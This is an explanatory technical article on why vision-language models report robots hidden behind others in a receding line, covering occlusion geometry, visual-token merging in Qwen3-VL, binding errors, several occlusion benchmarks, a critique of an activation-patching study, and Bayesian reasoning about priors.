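# Why vision-language models report robots they cannot see: occlusion and hallucination in a line of robots

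## Robots in a line and what one camera can see of them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer model that takes an image and text and answers in text. It can caption a photograph, count objects or describe what a person is doing, and engineers have begun to build VLMs into robot systems that act on such descriptions. Occlusion occurs when an object nearer the camera hides all or part of another, and it leaves gaps in almost any picture of a crowded scene. VLMs also hallucinate, which means they report as seen something the image does not support, even if it happens to be true of the scene. Hidden objects make this error more likely, because the image contains little or nothing that could correct it.

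In this example, five identical robots, each 30 centimetres tall, stand in a straight line that runs directly away from a camera. In the picture, the line is vertical. The nearest robot is the largest and lowest, and any visible parts of the others appear above it, smaller the farther away they are. Someone gives this picture to a VLM and asks how many robots there are and what each one is doing.

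This example is constructed. No published experiment seems to have tested a VLM on a receding line of identical robots, though a few come close. Venkatesh and Min (2024), in *ZeroCAP*, used a VLM to help arrange small robots around objects, but their camera was overhead, where robots on a floor do not hide one another. *LLM2Swarm* (2024) mentions an informal trial in which ChatGPT-4o wrongly classed a video of simulated robots wandering at random as successful flocking, but the trial did not test occlusion. The most similar work is *Co-GLANCE* (2026), a system that pairs a drone with a ground robot. Its prompt instructs a VLM to distinguish "object present" from "occlusion present" and to flag the hidden spaces in the drone's view.

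### From pixels to a sentence

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a modern VLM into three parts. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns every patch into a visual token, the vector (a list of numbers) that stands for that small region inside the model. A connector lets the language model draw on those vectors. The language model then writes the answer piece by piece, each piece being a word or part of a word. Write v for the visual tokens, q for the question and t₁, t₂ and so on for the pieces of the answer. The model gives the whole answer the probability

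p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | v, q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | v, q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Every word therefore depends on the picture, the question and the words before it, but the product does not show which of these made a word likely. The model can output "five" because the patches show five robots or because the question mentioned a team of five, and the reader cannot tell which from the word alone.

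### What reaches the camera

Geometry determines how much of the line the patches could show. We can model the camera as a pinhole, held level at height h and looking straight down the line, and the robots as flat upright boards of height H and equal width. A point at height Y and distance Z then appears f(h − Y)/Z pixels below the middle row of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. A robot's top edge is f(h − H)/Z pixels below the middle row and its bottom edge is fh/Z pixels below it, so its full height in the image is fH/Z pixels.

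Now put one robot at distance Z₁ and the next at Z₂. The nearer board covers the picture from its own top edge down, so what remains of the robot behind is the gap between the two top edges:

visible strip = f(h − H)(1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂)

This holds when h exceeds H, and the strip can never be taller than the hidden robot's full image height, fH/Z₂. If the camera is no higher than the robots, the strip has zero height, because the farther board's top edge appears level with the nearer one's or below it. Nothing shows at the sides either, because the nearer board is wider in the image.

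The values below are for H = 0.3 m, f = 1,000 pixels and robots at 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 m.

| Robot | Distance | Full image height | Visible, camera at 0.3 m | Visible, camera at 0.4 m | Visible, camera at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m | 150 px | 150 px (all) | 150 px (all) | 150 px (all) |
| 2 | 2.5 m | 120 px | 0 | 10 px (8%) | 70 px (58%) |
| 3 | 3 m | 100 px | 0 | 6.7 px (7%) | 47 px (47%) |
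| 4 | 3.5 m | 86 px | 0 | 4.8 px (6%) | 33 px (39%) |
| 5 | 4 m | 75 px | 0 | 3.6 px (5%) | 25 px (33%) |

Raising the camera ten centimetres, to 0.4 m, brings a thin strip of each of the four hidden rear robots into view. Together the strips add only 25 pixels to the first robot's 150, and each is narrower than a 16-pixel patch, so the encoder may lose it before it reaches the language model. On a sensor tall enough to fit the whole line, the second robot comes fully into view only at a camera height of 1.5 m, and the fifth at 2.4 m.

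Unlike a board, a real robot may have a mast or antenna that sticks out above the robot in front. A camera a little to one side would also see the robots' flanks, which is the reason to want a second viewpoint. But if each robot is 0.2 m deep, the rear edge of the first robot's roof blocks more of the second robot's front, and the 70-pixel strip shrinks to about 38 pixels, though the camera also sees the first robot's roof. These details change the exact figures, but a camera at or below roof height, looking straight along a line of identical box-shaped robots, still records one robot.

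Theorists of robot swarms use cruder models of the same situation. In *Arbitrary Pattern Formation by Asynchronous Opaque Robots with Lights* (2019), robots are points, and one robot sees another only if no third robot lies on the straight segment between them, so a robot at the end of a line of five sees only its neighbour. *Collisionless Pattern Discovery in Robot Swarms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives robots solid round bodies and places an imaginary lamp at the centre of the observing robot. Another robot counts as occluded if any part of it falls in a third robot's shadow. Applied to the table, this rule counts robots 2 to 5 as occluded at camera heights of both 0.3 m and 1 m. Calling a robot "occluded" therefore doesn't specify whether any of it is still visible.

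### Weak evidence and no evidence

For a VLM, the most important difference is between partial and total occlusion. Under partial occlusion, the camera still captures some pixels of the hidden robot. This evidence is weak, but a sharper image or a better encoder could get more out of it. Under total occlusion, the camera captures none. Apart from shadows and reflections, a picture of five robots taken from 0.3 m is identical to a picture of the first robot alone taken from the same spot. Given the same question, a VLM assigns the same probabilities to its answers for both pictures, so it is as likely to answer "five" when there is one robot as when there are five. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the image contains no information about the robots behind the first.

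Amodal completion means working out the hidden part of an object or pattern from the visible part. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) compares three rules for how much of it to allow in simulated swarms of 40 small robots that steer by sight. A robot could ignore every neighbour that was not fully visible, accept a neighbour whose centre was visible, or complete any visible fragment into a whole robot. Applied to the line as seen from 1 m, the strictest rule gives one robot, the middle rule two (58 per cent of the second robot shows, but only 47 per cent of the third), and full completion all five. Seen from 0.3 m, all three rules give one. A fourth rule in the study, called X-RAY, detects every robot in range regardless of what stands in between. The researchers used it as an ideal baseline and noted that no visual sensor could implement it. A VLM that reports five robots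 from the low camera is in effect giving the X-RAY result.

Shefi and colleagues point out that a robot may also mistake a partly hidden neighbour for a complete one farther away, since apparent size is its main clue to distance. In the table, the visible strip of the second robot is 70 pixels high when the camera is at a height of 1 m. A whole robot with that image height would be 1,000 × 0.3/70, or about 4.3 m, from the camera, but the second robot is only 2.5 m away. With the camera at 0.4 m, the same calculation would put it 30 m away.

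VLMs have been poor at noticing that an object is partly hidden, which they must do before they can complete it. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) pasted generated objects into photographs, so that they knew exactly what each one covered, and put 4,588 multiple-choice questions to 22 models. One of the simplest tasks was to say whether a named object was partially occluded. Many models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 76.7 per cent and three human volunteers averaged 96.7 per cent. Most of the models leaned towards "no", which means they took the visible part for the whole. When models had to pick the right description of an object's complete appearance from four options, their average accuracy fell from 57.3 per cent with less than a fifth of the object hidden to 36.8 per cent with two fifths or more hidden.

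Every robot behind the first is in that hardest band, even from 1 m. At that distance, the front robot hides 42 per cent of the second, and the fourth hides 67 per cent of the fifth. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The researchers also discarded any picture in which the target was too covered to recognise, so their results don't cover total occlusion.

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) does test models on fully hidden objects. The researchers took existing photographs of objects in regular arrangements, covered part of each with a black box, and asked models for the total count on the assumption that the pattern continued behind the box. They measured error as the gap between the true count and the answer, divided by the sum of the two. The average error of four VLMs rose from 21.1 per cent on the uncovered photographs to 27.4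 per cent on the covered ones. People's error on a sample of the covered photographs was 3.8 per cent.

The test is fair only because the visible objects give indirect evidence of where the hidden ones are. The researchers note that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to infer those positions without a pattern. The robot line seen from 0.3 m provides no pattern, because only one robot is visible. The image shows no spacing to continue and no sign that there is a line.

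### Four answers to the same question

Suppose there are five robots in the room, the camera is at 0.3 m, and the VLM answers "I see five robots". The number is correct, but the answer is still a hallucination because the image doesn't support it. The same image could have come from a room with one robot or nine. The model must have gotten the number from something other than the image, perhaps the wording of the question or what it learned about robots in training. If the camera were at 1 m, the image would support the same answer, because part of each robot would be visible.

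"I see one; others may be hidden" is a sound answer from the low camera, but almost any object might have something behind it, so the answer must be more specific to be useful. The prompt in *Co-GLANCE* counts an object as an occlusion only when it hides a space large enough for a standing or crouching person, and it lists "maybe hidden area" as a bad label. A similar test is possible for the line of robots. The line of sight over the first robot's top edge meets the floor at distance Z₁h/(h − H). From 1 m up, that distance is 2.9 m, so the robot hides less than a metre of floor. From 0.4 m, it is 8 m. From 0.3 m, the line of sight never reaches the floor, so any number of equally tall robots could stand behind the first.

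A VLM that states this, or that cites a work order in its prompt listing five robots, makes an inference about a hidden object. Such an inference is a statement that an unseen object is probably there, presented as a conclusion along with the reasons for it. GPT-4o produced something similar in *CAPTURE* when it counted 18 visible bottle caps, added 5 more behind the black box, and gave 23 as an estimated total. The true total was 19, but a reader could tell which part of the count was guesswork.

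The mistake "I see one long robot" comes mainly from partial occlusion. From 0.4 m, the picture contains a column 175 pixels tall with four faint edges near the top, which a model could easily read as ridges on a single body. In *Purely vision-based collective movement of robots* (2024), ten real robots steering by camera had a similar problem. Their controller did not tell individual neighbours apart, so robots that overlapped in the view became overlapping blobs. The group still moved together well. Merging is a much bigger problem for a robot that has to count its neighbours than for one that only has to stay near them.

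The worst answer of the four is "the third robot is carrying a box". *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) uses a common classification that sorts hallucinations into absent objects, wrong attributes of visible objects (including their actions and number) and wrong relations between objects. The third robot is not visible from the low camera, so a model that gives this answer has invented a robot, a box and a relation between them. The view from the high camera, at 1 m, supports only part of the answer, because it shows only the upper half of the third robot. A box on the robot's roof would be visible, but the second robot would hide a box that the third held low in front of it.

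### Why benchmarks would score the answers differently

Researchers disagree on which of these answers to call hallucinations. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses the word for contradictions between the visual input and the text. Read literally, this definition excludes "there are five robots", because a picture of one robot does not contradict the presence of four more behind it. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) separates unfaithfulness to the image from conflict with established world knowledge, and the second category hardly applies to the number of robots in one particular room. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*. They told their annotators to mark any factual claim that the image could not verify, but to leave expressions of uncertainty such as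 "it looks like" unmarked, because they regard those as desirable. Under these rules, an annotator looking at the low camera's image would mark "there are five robots" as a hallucination but accept "others may be hidden".

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) explain much of the disagreement. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, they argue that every definition assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines what the model can observe, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. An evaluator splits the output into single claims and marks each as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

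"I see five robots" contains two claims, that five robots exist and that five are in view. The first is true if the reference world is the room and unknown if it is the picture. The second is false from the low camera in either case. Without the word "see", the statement would no longer be a hallucination on this definition, but Mickus and colleagues' annotators would still mark it as one. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark, likewise checks claims against a fully specified reference world instead of a single scene. In *CAPTURE*, the instruction to continue the pattern makes the hidden objects part of the correct answer.

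For a line of robots, the stricter rule is easier to justify because scoring answers against the room can reward a model that ignores the picture. Suppose every picture in a test set comes from the low camera and every line has five robots. A model that always answers "five" would get a perfect score when its answers were compared with the number of robots in the room, and it would make its first error only when someone removed a robot.

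## How the model encodes overlapping robots and where depth order may be lost

Part of a hidden robot can appear in the image and still have no effect on the model's answer. The encoder, the connector or the language model could blur the boundary between two robots or lose depth order, meaning which objects are in front of which from the camera's view.

### From patches to merged tokens

Qwen3-VL is a family of VLMs with published weights, so outside researchers can inspect its internal vectors. In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026) examine the version with 8 billion parameters and report a patch size of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers, then passes the vectors through 27 blocks, where each patch's vector can take up information from other patches.

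The connector in Qwen3-VL is a visual-token merger. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two group of neighbouring visual tokens into one before passing it to the language model. Each merged token covers 32 by 32 pixels.

From a camera at 0.4 m, the visible strip of the second robot is 10 pixels high. If it lies within one row of merged tokens, it fills 31 per cent of the row's height, and the fifth robot's strip fills 11 per cent. The four strips together are 25 pixels high, so four robots share one row of tokens, or two if the boundary between rows cuts across them. From 1 m, the strips are between 0.8 and 2.2 tokens high, which gives each robot roughly a row or more. If software halves the picture's width and height before encoding, the 10-pixel strip seen from 0.4 m shrinks to 5 pixels, or 16 per cent of a token's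 height.

A token can preserve a robot's edge even if the edge fills only a small share of its area. An area of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, three for each pixel. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the merger turns four vectors of 1,152 numbers each, 4,608 in total, into one vector of 4,096. This vector has more numbers than the area has colour values, so its size does not force the model to lose the edge. What the token keeps depends on training. The Qwen team first trained the merger alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text in images. They then trained the whole model in three further stages, on about 2.1 trillion tokens in total. The training data included examples of locating objects and of spatial reasoning in three dimensions, but these do not necessarily teach the merger to keep a thin strip separate from the robot in front of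 it.

Qwen3-VL also has three side routes past the main merger. They adapt *DeepStack* (2024), a method that feeds high-resolution visual tokens into several layers of the language model without lengthening its input. Qwen3-VL instead takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder (blocks 8, 16 and 24 in the 8-billion-parameter model), runs each set through its own merger, and adds the results inside the first three layers of the language model. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* that all four routes use the same grid. The side routes may carry simpler features such as edges, but they do not give Qwen3-VL a finer grid for a thin strip.

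### Which feature belongs to which robot

Even if every strip gets through, the model still has to work out which features belong to the same robot, which researchers call the binding problem. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate it with two pictures: a red square with a blue circle, and a blue square with a red circle. Both contain red, blue, a square and a circle, so a list of features cannot distinguish the two pictures.

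Suppose the second robot has raised an arm and the third has switched on a lamp. A model that registers both features but binds them wrongly might describe a single robot with a raised arm and a lit lamp. Both features are in the image, so the error is hard to catch. Counting the robots doesn't require knowing which one has which feature, but the model still has to keep them distinct as objects.

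*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) examined VLMs' failures in terms of the binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cited five earlier studies to show that models become noticeably worse at matching objects with their features when a scene is cluttered or the objects share features. A line of identical robots meets both conditions.

Assouel and colleagues also found that VLMs keep objects apart with internal labels based on position rather than appearance, and they traced binding errors to failures of this labelling. Such labels should help with identical robots, which differ only in position. But overlap removes much of this benefit, because from 0.4 m the visible parts of the four rear robots lie one above another within 25 pixels, so their positions in the image are almost the same too. We should therefore expect a model to merge the robots or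 mix up their features, although this is a prediction from the labelling mechanism, not a measured result.

Recent models do handle an easier version of the problem. Du and colleagues took photographs that each contained two separate, non-overlapping objects and changed the colour of one from red to blue in the features that enter through the main merger. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 81 of 124 answers about the recoloured object changed to blue, but only one answer about the other object did. With synthetic shapes, they also moved the altered features to the other object's position, and the effect moved with them. This fits the idea of labels based on position, but the test provides little evidence about objects that share a position.

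In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, seven very simple visual tasks, such as telling whether two circles overlapped or counting the circles in a figure like the Olympic logo. The models' average accuracy was 58.07 per cent. They had particular difficulty when shapes overlapped or lay close together, and changing the image resolution or line thickness did not solve this. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) notes that knowledge of everyday scenes was of little use in these tasks because the pictures were plain line graphics.

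Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues then trained linear probes on the encoders' vectors. A linear probe is a very simple classifier, so if it can read an answer from the vectors, they must contain the information in an accessible form. The probes showed that the encoders captured enough information to solve the tasks, and the researchers concluded that the language models failed to turn it into correct answers. A wrong count of the robots therefore does not prove that the encoder missed the strips.

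The 58 per cent figure comes from models from 2024, so it does not measure current ones. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on harder occlusion questions, with thin slivers of overlap, low contrast, blur and smaller objects. The slivers are the closest match in this literature to the strips in the robot line. The study also shows why it is now hard to separate poor vision from poor reasoning. When the researchers asked six commercial models for a direct answer, the models still generated hidden reasoning on 51.7 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and the question set. At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra almost stopped generating hidden reasoning on the occlusion questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 still did so on 22.8 per cent of them, and Gemini 4 Argon did not accept the setting.

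### Questions that depend on depth order

Maheshwari and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,034 samples to test whether VLMs represent a scene in three dimensions or only list what is in it. They generated pictures of cluttered indoor scenes with an image model, which let them control how many objects stood in front of one another. In the occlusion scenes, they arranged objects in chains of three to five, at distances of up to 5 m, much like the line of robots. Fifteen trained annotators checked the pictures, wrote the correct answers and graded all 18,204 responses from six VLMs, and five reviewers checked their work.

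Three of the tasks test occlusion. Each has a counterpart in the robot line as seen from 1 m:

- **Removal.** The model must list the partly hidden objects that would become fully visible if someone took away a named object. Without the first robot, the second would be fully visible. The third would not, because the second still covers part of it.
- **Multi-object removal.** The model must name the smallest set of objects that someone would have to take away to make a given object fully visible. This can be fewer than all the objects in front. To see the whole fifth robot, it is enough to remove the third and fourth, because the first and second appear too low in the picture to cover it.
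- **Transparency.** The model must list what would show through a named object if it became transparent. A transparent first robot would reveal the lower part of the second and nothing of the third.

In a fourth task, the model must identify which objects have visible reflections. In the last two, it must find swaps that would put four objects into a given left-to-right order without collisions. These two are controls because everything the model needs is visible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

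| Model | Removal | Multi-object removal | Transparency | Reflections | One swap | One or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 22.9 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21.0 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 80.7 | 67.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 14.6 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
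| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 67.6 | 53.3 |

Accuracy ranged from 6 to 45 per cent on the occlusion tasks and from 53 to 97 per cent on the swaps. The three occlusion tasks differ in wording and in the steps they require, yet five of the six models scored within 12 points across all three. Maheshwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures share a cause, which is that the models do not represent depth order. The largest Qwen model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but accuracy on the removal task rises only from 14.9 to 22.9 per cent between them.

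The gap between scores on occlusion and swaps probably overstates the difference in ability. The annotators gave no partial credit, so a model that named two of three hidden objects got the same mark as one that named none. If a model judged each of three objects correctly 70 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole list right only 34 per cent of the time. A one-swap answer requires only one pair of objects. The swap prompts also state that only horizontal positions matter for the order, so a model can mostly solve the task without knowing which objects are behind others. The models rarely proposed swaps that would cause a collision (at most 6.7 per cent of samples), but this is weaker evidence of three-dimensional understanding than the researchers suggest.

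Image resolution may also explain some of the failures. The pictures measured 720 by 480 pixels, and the researchers told the image generator to draw an object 5 m away at 5 per cent of the frame's height, or 24 pixels. That is shorter than one merged token in Qwen3-VL, even before another object covers part of it. Some apparent failures to represent depth could therefore be failures to make out a small object.

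The reflection task produced the lowest scores. The researchers again generated scenes instead of photographing them, this time with seven reflected objects, and edited out two of the reflections. A model that assumed every object on a shiny surface had a reflection would therefore list all seven and fail. No model got more than 7 per cent right. A VLM in a robot system may well miss robots that the camera can see only as reflections in a glossy wall.

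### What the benchmark leaves open for robots

The six models in the study are general-purpose, so a model trained for robotics might do better. Maheshwari and colleagues tested one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, on 200 questions that Gemini 3.1 had answered wrongly, 50 from each of the first four tasks. It got 28 right, or 14 per cent. It scored 18 per cent on removal, 22 on multi-object removal, 14 on transparency and 2 on reflections.

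The check shows that training for robotics left most of these errors in place. It does not show that the robotics model is worse than Gemini 3.1 or that its training was useless, because the check used only questions that Gemini 3.1 had got wrong. If the robotics model also answered correctly everything that Gemini 3.1 got right, its accuracy on the whole removal task would be about 54 per cent, compared with 44 for Gemini 3.1. If it got some of those questions wrong, it could be no better than Gemini 3.1, or even worse.

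The benchmark's annotators sorted wrong responses into two groups. They marked a response "incorrect" if every object it named was in the scene, and "hallucinated" if it named something they could not find there or badly misidentified an object. The paper does not give the share of responses in each group, so it does not show how often occlusion leads to hallucination. A score of 23 per cent on the removal task means that 77 per cent of the answers were wrong, but we cannot tell how many of those were marked "hallucinated".

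Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to the robot line. The researchers never sampled two objects with the same basic name, and they excluded any similar-looking duplicates that the image generator produced. Identical robots would have been excluded, so the scores don't reflect the added difficulty of telling them apart. The questions in the removal task are also about objects that are already partly visible, which matches the robot line with the camera at 0.4 m or 1 m but not at 0.3 m.

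OpenAI and Google have since released newer models than those in the table, but no benchmark results for them seem to have appeared, so the scores are evidence about models up to early 2026. Gemini 3.1's lead also shows how much performance can differ between models released around the same time.

### Where the model's attention goes

To find out why the models failed, Maheshwari and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose 163 of its failures on the three occlusion tasks and first measured attention, the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes to the language model's next output.

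They divided each picture's tokens into three regions. The target region contains the named object. The depth-correct region lies near the target and at the right depth for the answer, which means behind the target for removal and transparency, and in front of it for multi-object removal. A separate model estimated the depths, and a token normally had to differ from the target's depth by at least 0.3 m. All other tokens with a reliable depth estimate formed the irrelevant region. Write A_T, A_D and A_I for the total attention on the target, depth-correct and irrelevant regions. The researchers' measure, which they call DGAR, is the share of attention on the depth-correct region:

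DGAR = A_D / (A_T + A_D + A_I)

If someone asked about removing the first robot, the target region would be that robot, and the depth-correct region would include the visible part of the second, which stands half a metre farther back. It would also include any nearby floor or wall far enough behind the first robot, because the measure tests depth, not whether an object is there.

In the 163 failures, well below 5 per cent of the attention went to the depth-correct region and about 80 per cent to the irrelevant one. No layer of the language model focused on the depth-correct region. The researchers classed every failure as "attention dispersed", rather than as attention fixed on the target or attention on the depth-correct region with a wrong answer.

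These numbers are less striking than they look because the regions differ in size. The researchers compare the depth-correct share with one third, which would be the expected value only if the three regions were equally large. Their own formula for chance uses the region's share of the tokens. A picture of 720 by 480 pixels produces roughly 340 merged tokens, so 5 per cent is about 17 tokens, or an area of about four by four. A depth-correct region smaller than that could receive 4 per cent of the attention and still exceed its share of the tokens. The irrelevant region usually covers most of the picture, so it will tend to receive the most total attention even when the model attends evenly to everything. The paper includes examples of correct answers where attention concentrated on the depth-correct region, but its averages cover only failures, and comparing them with the average for successes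 would be more informative.

### Does the merger lose the depth order?

Attention weights do not show whether a region affects the answer, so the researchers used activation patching. They damaged the input, then restored the model's original internal vectors at one site to see whether the original output came back.

They first ran the model on the intact picture and recorded its most probable next token, t*, and that token's probability, p_clean. They then replaced the vectors of some patches with random noise at the input to the first encoder block and measured the probability of t* again, p_corr. In one version they damaged the patches of the named object, and in the other the patches of the depth-correct region. They called a case grounded in the damaged region if the probability fell by more than 0.05 or another token became the most probable. They called it ungrounded if the probability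 fell by less than 0.01 and t* remained the most probable token.

For the grounded cases, they ran the damaged picture again, but at one site ℓ they put back the vectors from the intact run. This gave a third probability, p_rest,ℓ, and a recovery score:

S_ℓ = (p_rest,ℓ(t*) − p_corr(t*)) / (p_clean(t*) − p_corr(t*))

Suppose the token has a probability of 0.8 with the intact picture and 0.3 with the damaged one. If restoring a site raises the probability to 0.4, the recovery score is (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. A score of 1 means the original probability is fully restored. The researchers tested 17 sites: five encoder blocks, the main merger, the three mergers on the side routes and eight layers of the language model.

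Recovery was close to 1 at all five encoder blocks, fell to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the four mergers, and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the encoder contains the scene's spatial structure and that the merging stage makes it inaccessible to the language model.

The experiment does not establish this. All 163 cases are failures, so t* belongs to a wrong response, and high recovery means that the model has returned to that response. The encoder's vectors must therefore contain whatever led to the wrong answer, but high recovery is not evidence that they also contain the correct depth order. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues' probes are better evidence of that, though they tested flat shapes and other models.

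The order of the stages raises a second problem for the idea that the mergers destroy the information the answer depended on. Restoring block 23, the last encoder block the researchers tested, gave a recovery close to 1, even though anything restored there still had to pass through the mergers to reach the language model.

A simple chain of stages, in which each stage receives input only from the one before, could not produce this curve. Restoring the complete output of any stage would reproduce everything that follows, so recovery would be 1 at every site, however much information some stage discards. Recovery can dip only if damaged information bypasses the restored site or if the researchers restored only part of a stage's output.

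Qwen3-VL has four routes, one through the main merger and three through side mergers. When the researchers restored a single merger, the other routes still delivered damaged vectors, whereas restoring one of the first encoder blocks repairs all four. The dip could therefore result from testing the mergers one at a time, even if none of them loses spatial information.

This explanation also has a weakness. Restoring block 23 repairs the main route and the third side route, but it comes too late to repair the side routes that leave the encoder at blocks 8 and 16. Restoring the main merger repairs only the main route. The third side route would then have to account for most of the difference between a recovery near 1 and one of 0.3 or less.

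Du and colleagues' results make it doubtful that a side route matters so much. They set the side-route features of Qwen3-VL-8B to zero and asked 1,838 questions about the attributes of objects in photographs. Accuracy fell only from 72.5 to 72.2 per cent. It fell to 54.45 per cent when they set the main features to zero instead. When they recoloured an object only in the side routes, none of the model's answers about the photographs changed.

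Still, their experiment differs from the patching study. Random noise can disrupt a model's answers more than zeros do, and questions about attributes may depend less on the side routes than questions about depth. In the original DeepStack model, removing the extra features lowered performance by 1.65 points on attribute questions in Du and colleagues' main test and by 3.91 points on spatial questions in their exploratory runs. The side routes can also have more influence when the main route is damaged. When Du and colleagues reduced the colour in the main features of synthetic pictures, conflicting colours in the side routes had a stronger effect on the scores of the possible answers in all four models they tested.

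Incomplete restoration at the mergers is another possible cause. The paper lists the main merger's input as 4,096 numbers, but four vectors of 1,152 numbers make 4,608. This may only be an error in the description, though it is a reason to check the researchers' released code.

Noise on the named object changed the model's output more often than noise on the depth-correct region, and few cases were ungrounded under both. The researchers infer that the wrong answers came mainly from using the wrong part of the picture and seldom from the model's prior alone (the probabilities it assigns before taking the image into account). But a fall in probability of just over 0.05 counted as grounded, so an answer could pass this test even if most of its probability came from the prior.

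Maheshwari and colleagues qualify their finding more carefully than its wording suggests. They call the merger a candidate site, state that the evidence comes from one model, and name a larger Qwen model as the first place to repeat the attention analysis. They also note that all their scenes are synthetic, indoor, tabletop-sized and seen from a single viewpoint, and they plan to repeat the removal and reflection tasks with real photographs. They argue that artefacts in the pictures did not cause the failures, because scores were high on the swap tasks, which used pictures from the same generator.

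Two further experiments would test the merger more directly. The first would restore all four mergers together. If recovery then returned to 1, the dip would have come from restoring them separately. The second would train linear probes to read depth order from the vectors just before and just after merging, using pictures of a red robot in front of a blue one and the reverse. If the probes did well before the merger and poorly after it, the merger would be losing depth order, or at least making it much harder to read. If they did equally well at both points, the problem would be in how the language model uses the tokens.

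## How expectations fill in robots the image does not show

When the image does not make clear how many robots are in the line, a VLM can draw on its prior, which consists of what it learned in training and the information in the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with new evidence, lets us calculate how much of an answer can come from the prior and how much evidence it takes to overturn that prior.

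### Bayes' rule for a line of robots

Write n for the number of robots in the line. Then

P(n | image, prompt) ∝ P(image | n) × P(n | prompt)

The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood, which is the probability of getting this image if there are n robots. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities we multiply the two factors for each possible n and scale the results so they add up to 1.

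Suppose the prompt mentions a team of five, but some may be elsewhere. For simplicity, suppose also that the line has either five robots, with a prior of 0.7, or two, with a prior of 0.3. From a camera at 0.3 m, both lines produce the same picture of a single robot. The likelihoods are equal and cancel out, so the probability of five robots stays at 0.7.

Now raise the camera to 1 m, where 47 pixels of a third robot would show above the second. The image shows open floor there instead. Say this has a probability of 0.02 if there are five robots, because the other three could have fallen so far behind that they are out of the frame, and 0.9 if there are two. Then

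P(five) = (0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.014 / 0.284 ≈ 0.05

The table repeats the calculation for weaker evidence and for a stronger prior. In the middle row, the encoder has blurred the strip of floor, so the input that reaches the language model is only twice as likely if there are two robots as if there are five. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What reaches the language model | Likelihood if five | Likelihood if two | P(five) with prior 0.7 | P(five) with prior 0.99 |
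|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that distinguishes the two lines | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| A faint trace of floor behind the second robot | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Clear floor behind the second robot | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, "five" is still the more probable answer even though the camera captured evidence against it. Poor encoding and a strong prior can therefore lead to the same wrong count.

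The last column describes a prompt that is almost always right, such as a work order from a reliable system. Seeing clear floor then lowers the probability of "five" only to 0.69. This is a sound inference about the room, because it is more likely that three robots are out of view than that the work order is wrong.

Bayes' rule describes an ideal reasoner. A VLM need not weigh its prior and evidence this way, and it may ignore evidence it has. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question after changing the picture enough to clearly change the correct answer. If the model's answer stays the same, it either failed to register the change or gave it too little weight.

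### Objects that usually appear together

Training teaches a VLM which objects tend to appear together. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4V saw a picture of a whisk next to a knife. The model recognised the whisk when the question mentioned one, but answered "fork" when it had to name the objects itself, presumably because knives and forks are so often seen together.

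This kind of expectation depends partly on the picture, since the model has to notice the knife before it can expect a fork. We can split the image into the region in question, r, and its surroundings, c:

P(object | r, c, prompt) ∝ P(r | object, c) × P(object | c, prompt)

The surroundings set the expectation that a robot is present, and the region of the image where it would appear provides evidence for or against it. When a robot is completely hidden, only the surroundings provide evidence. Five charging docks along the wall, for example, would make five robots more probable even if none of them were visible.

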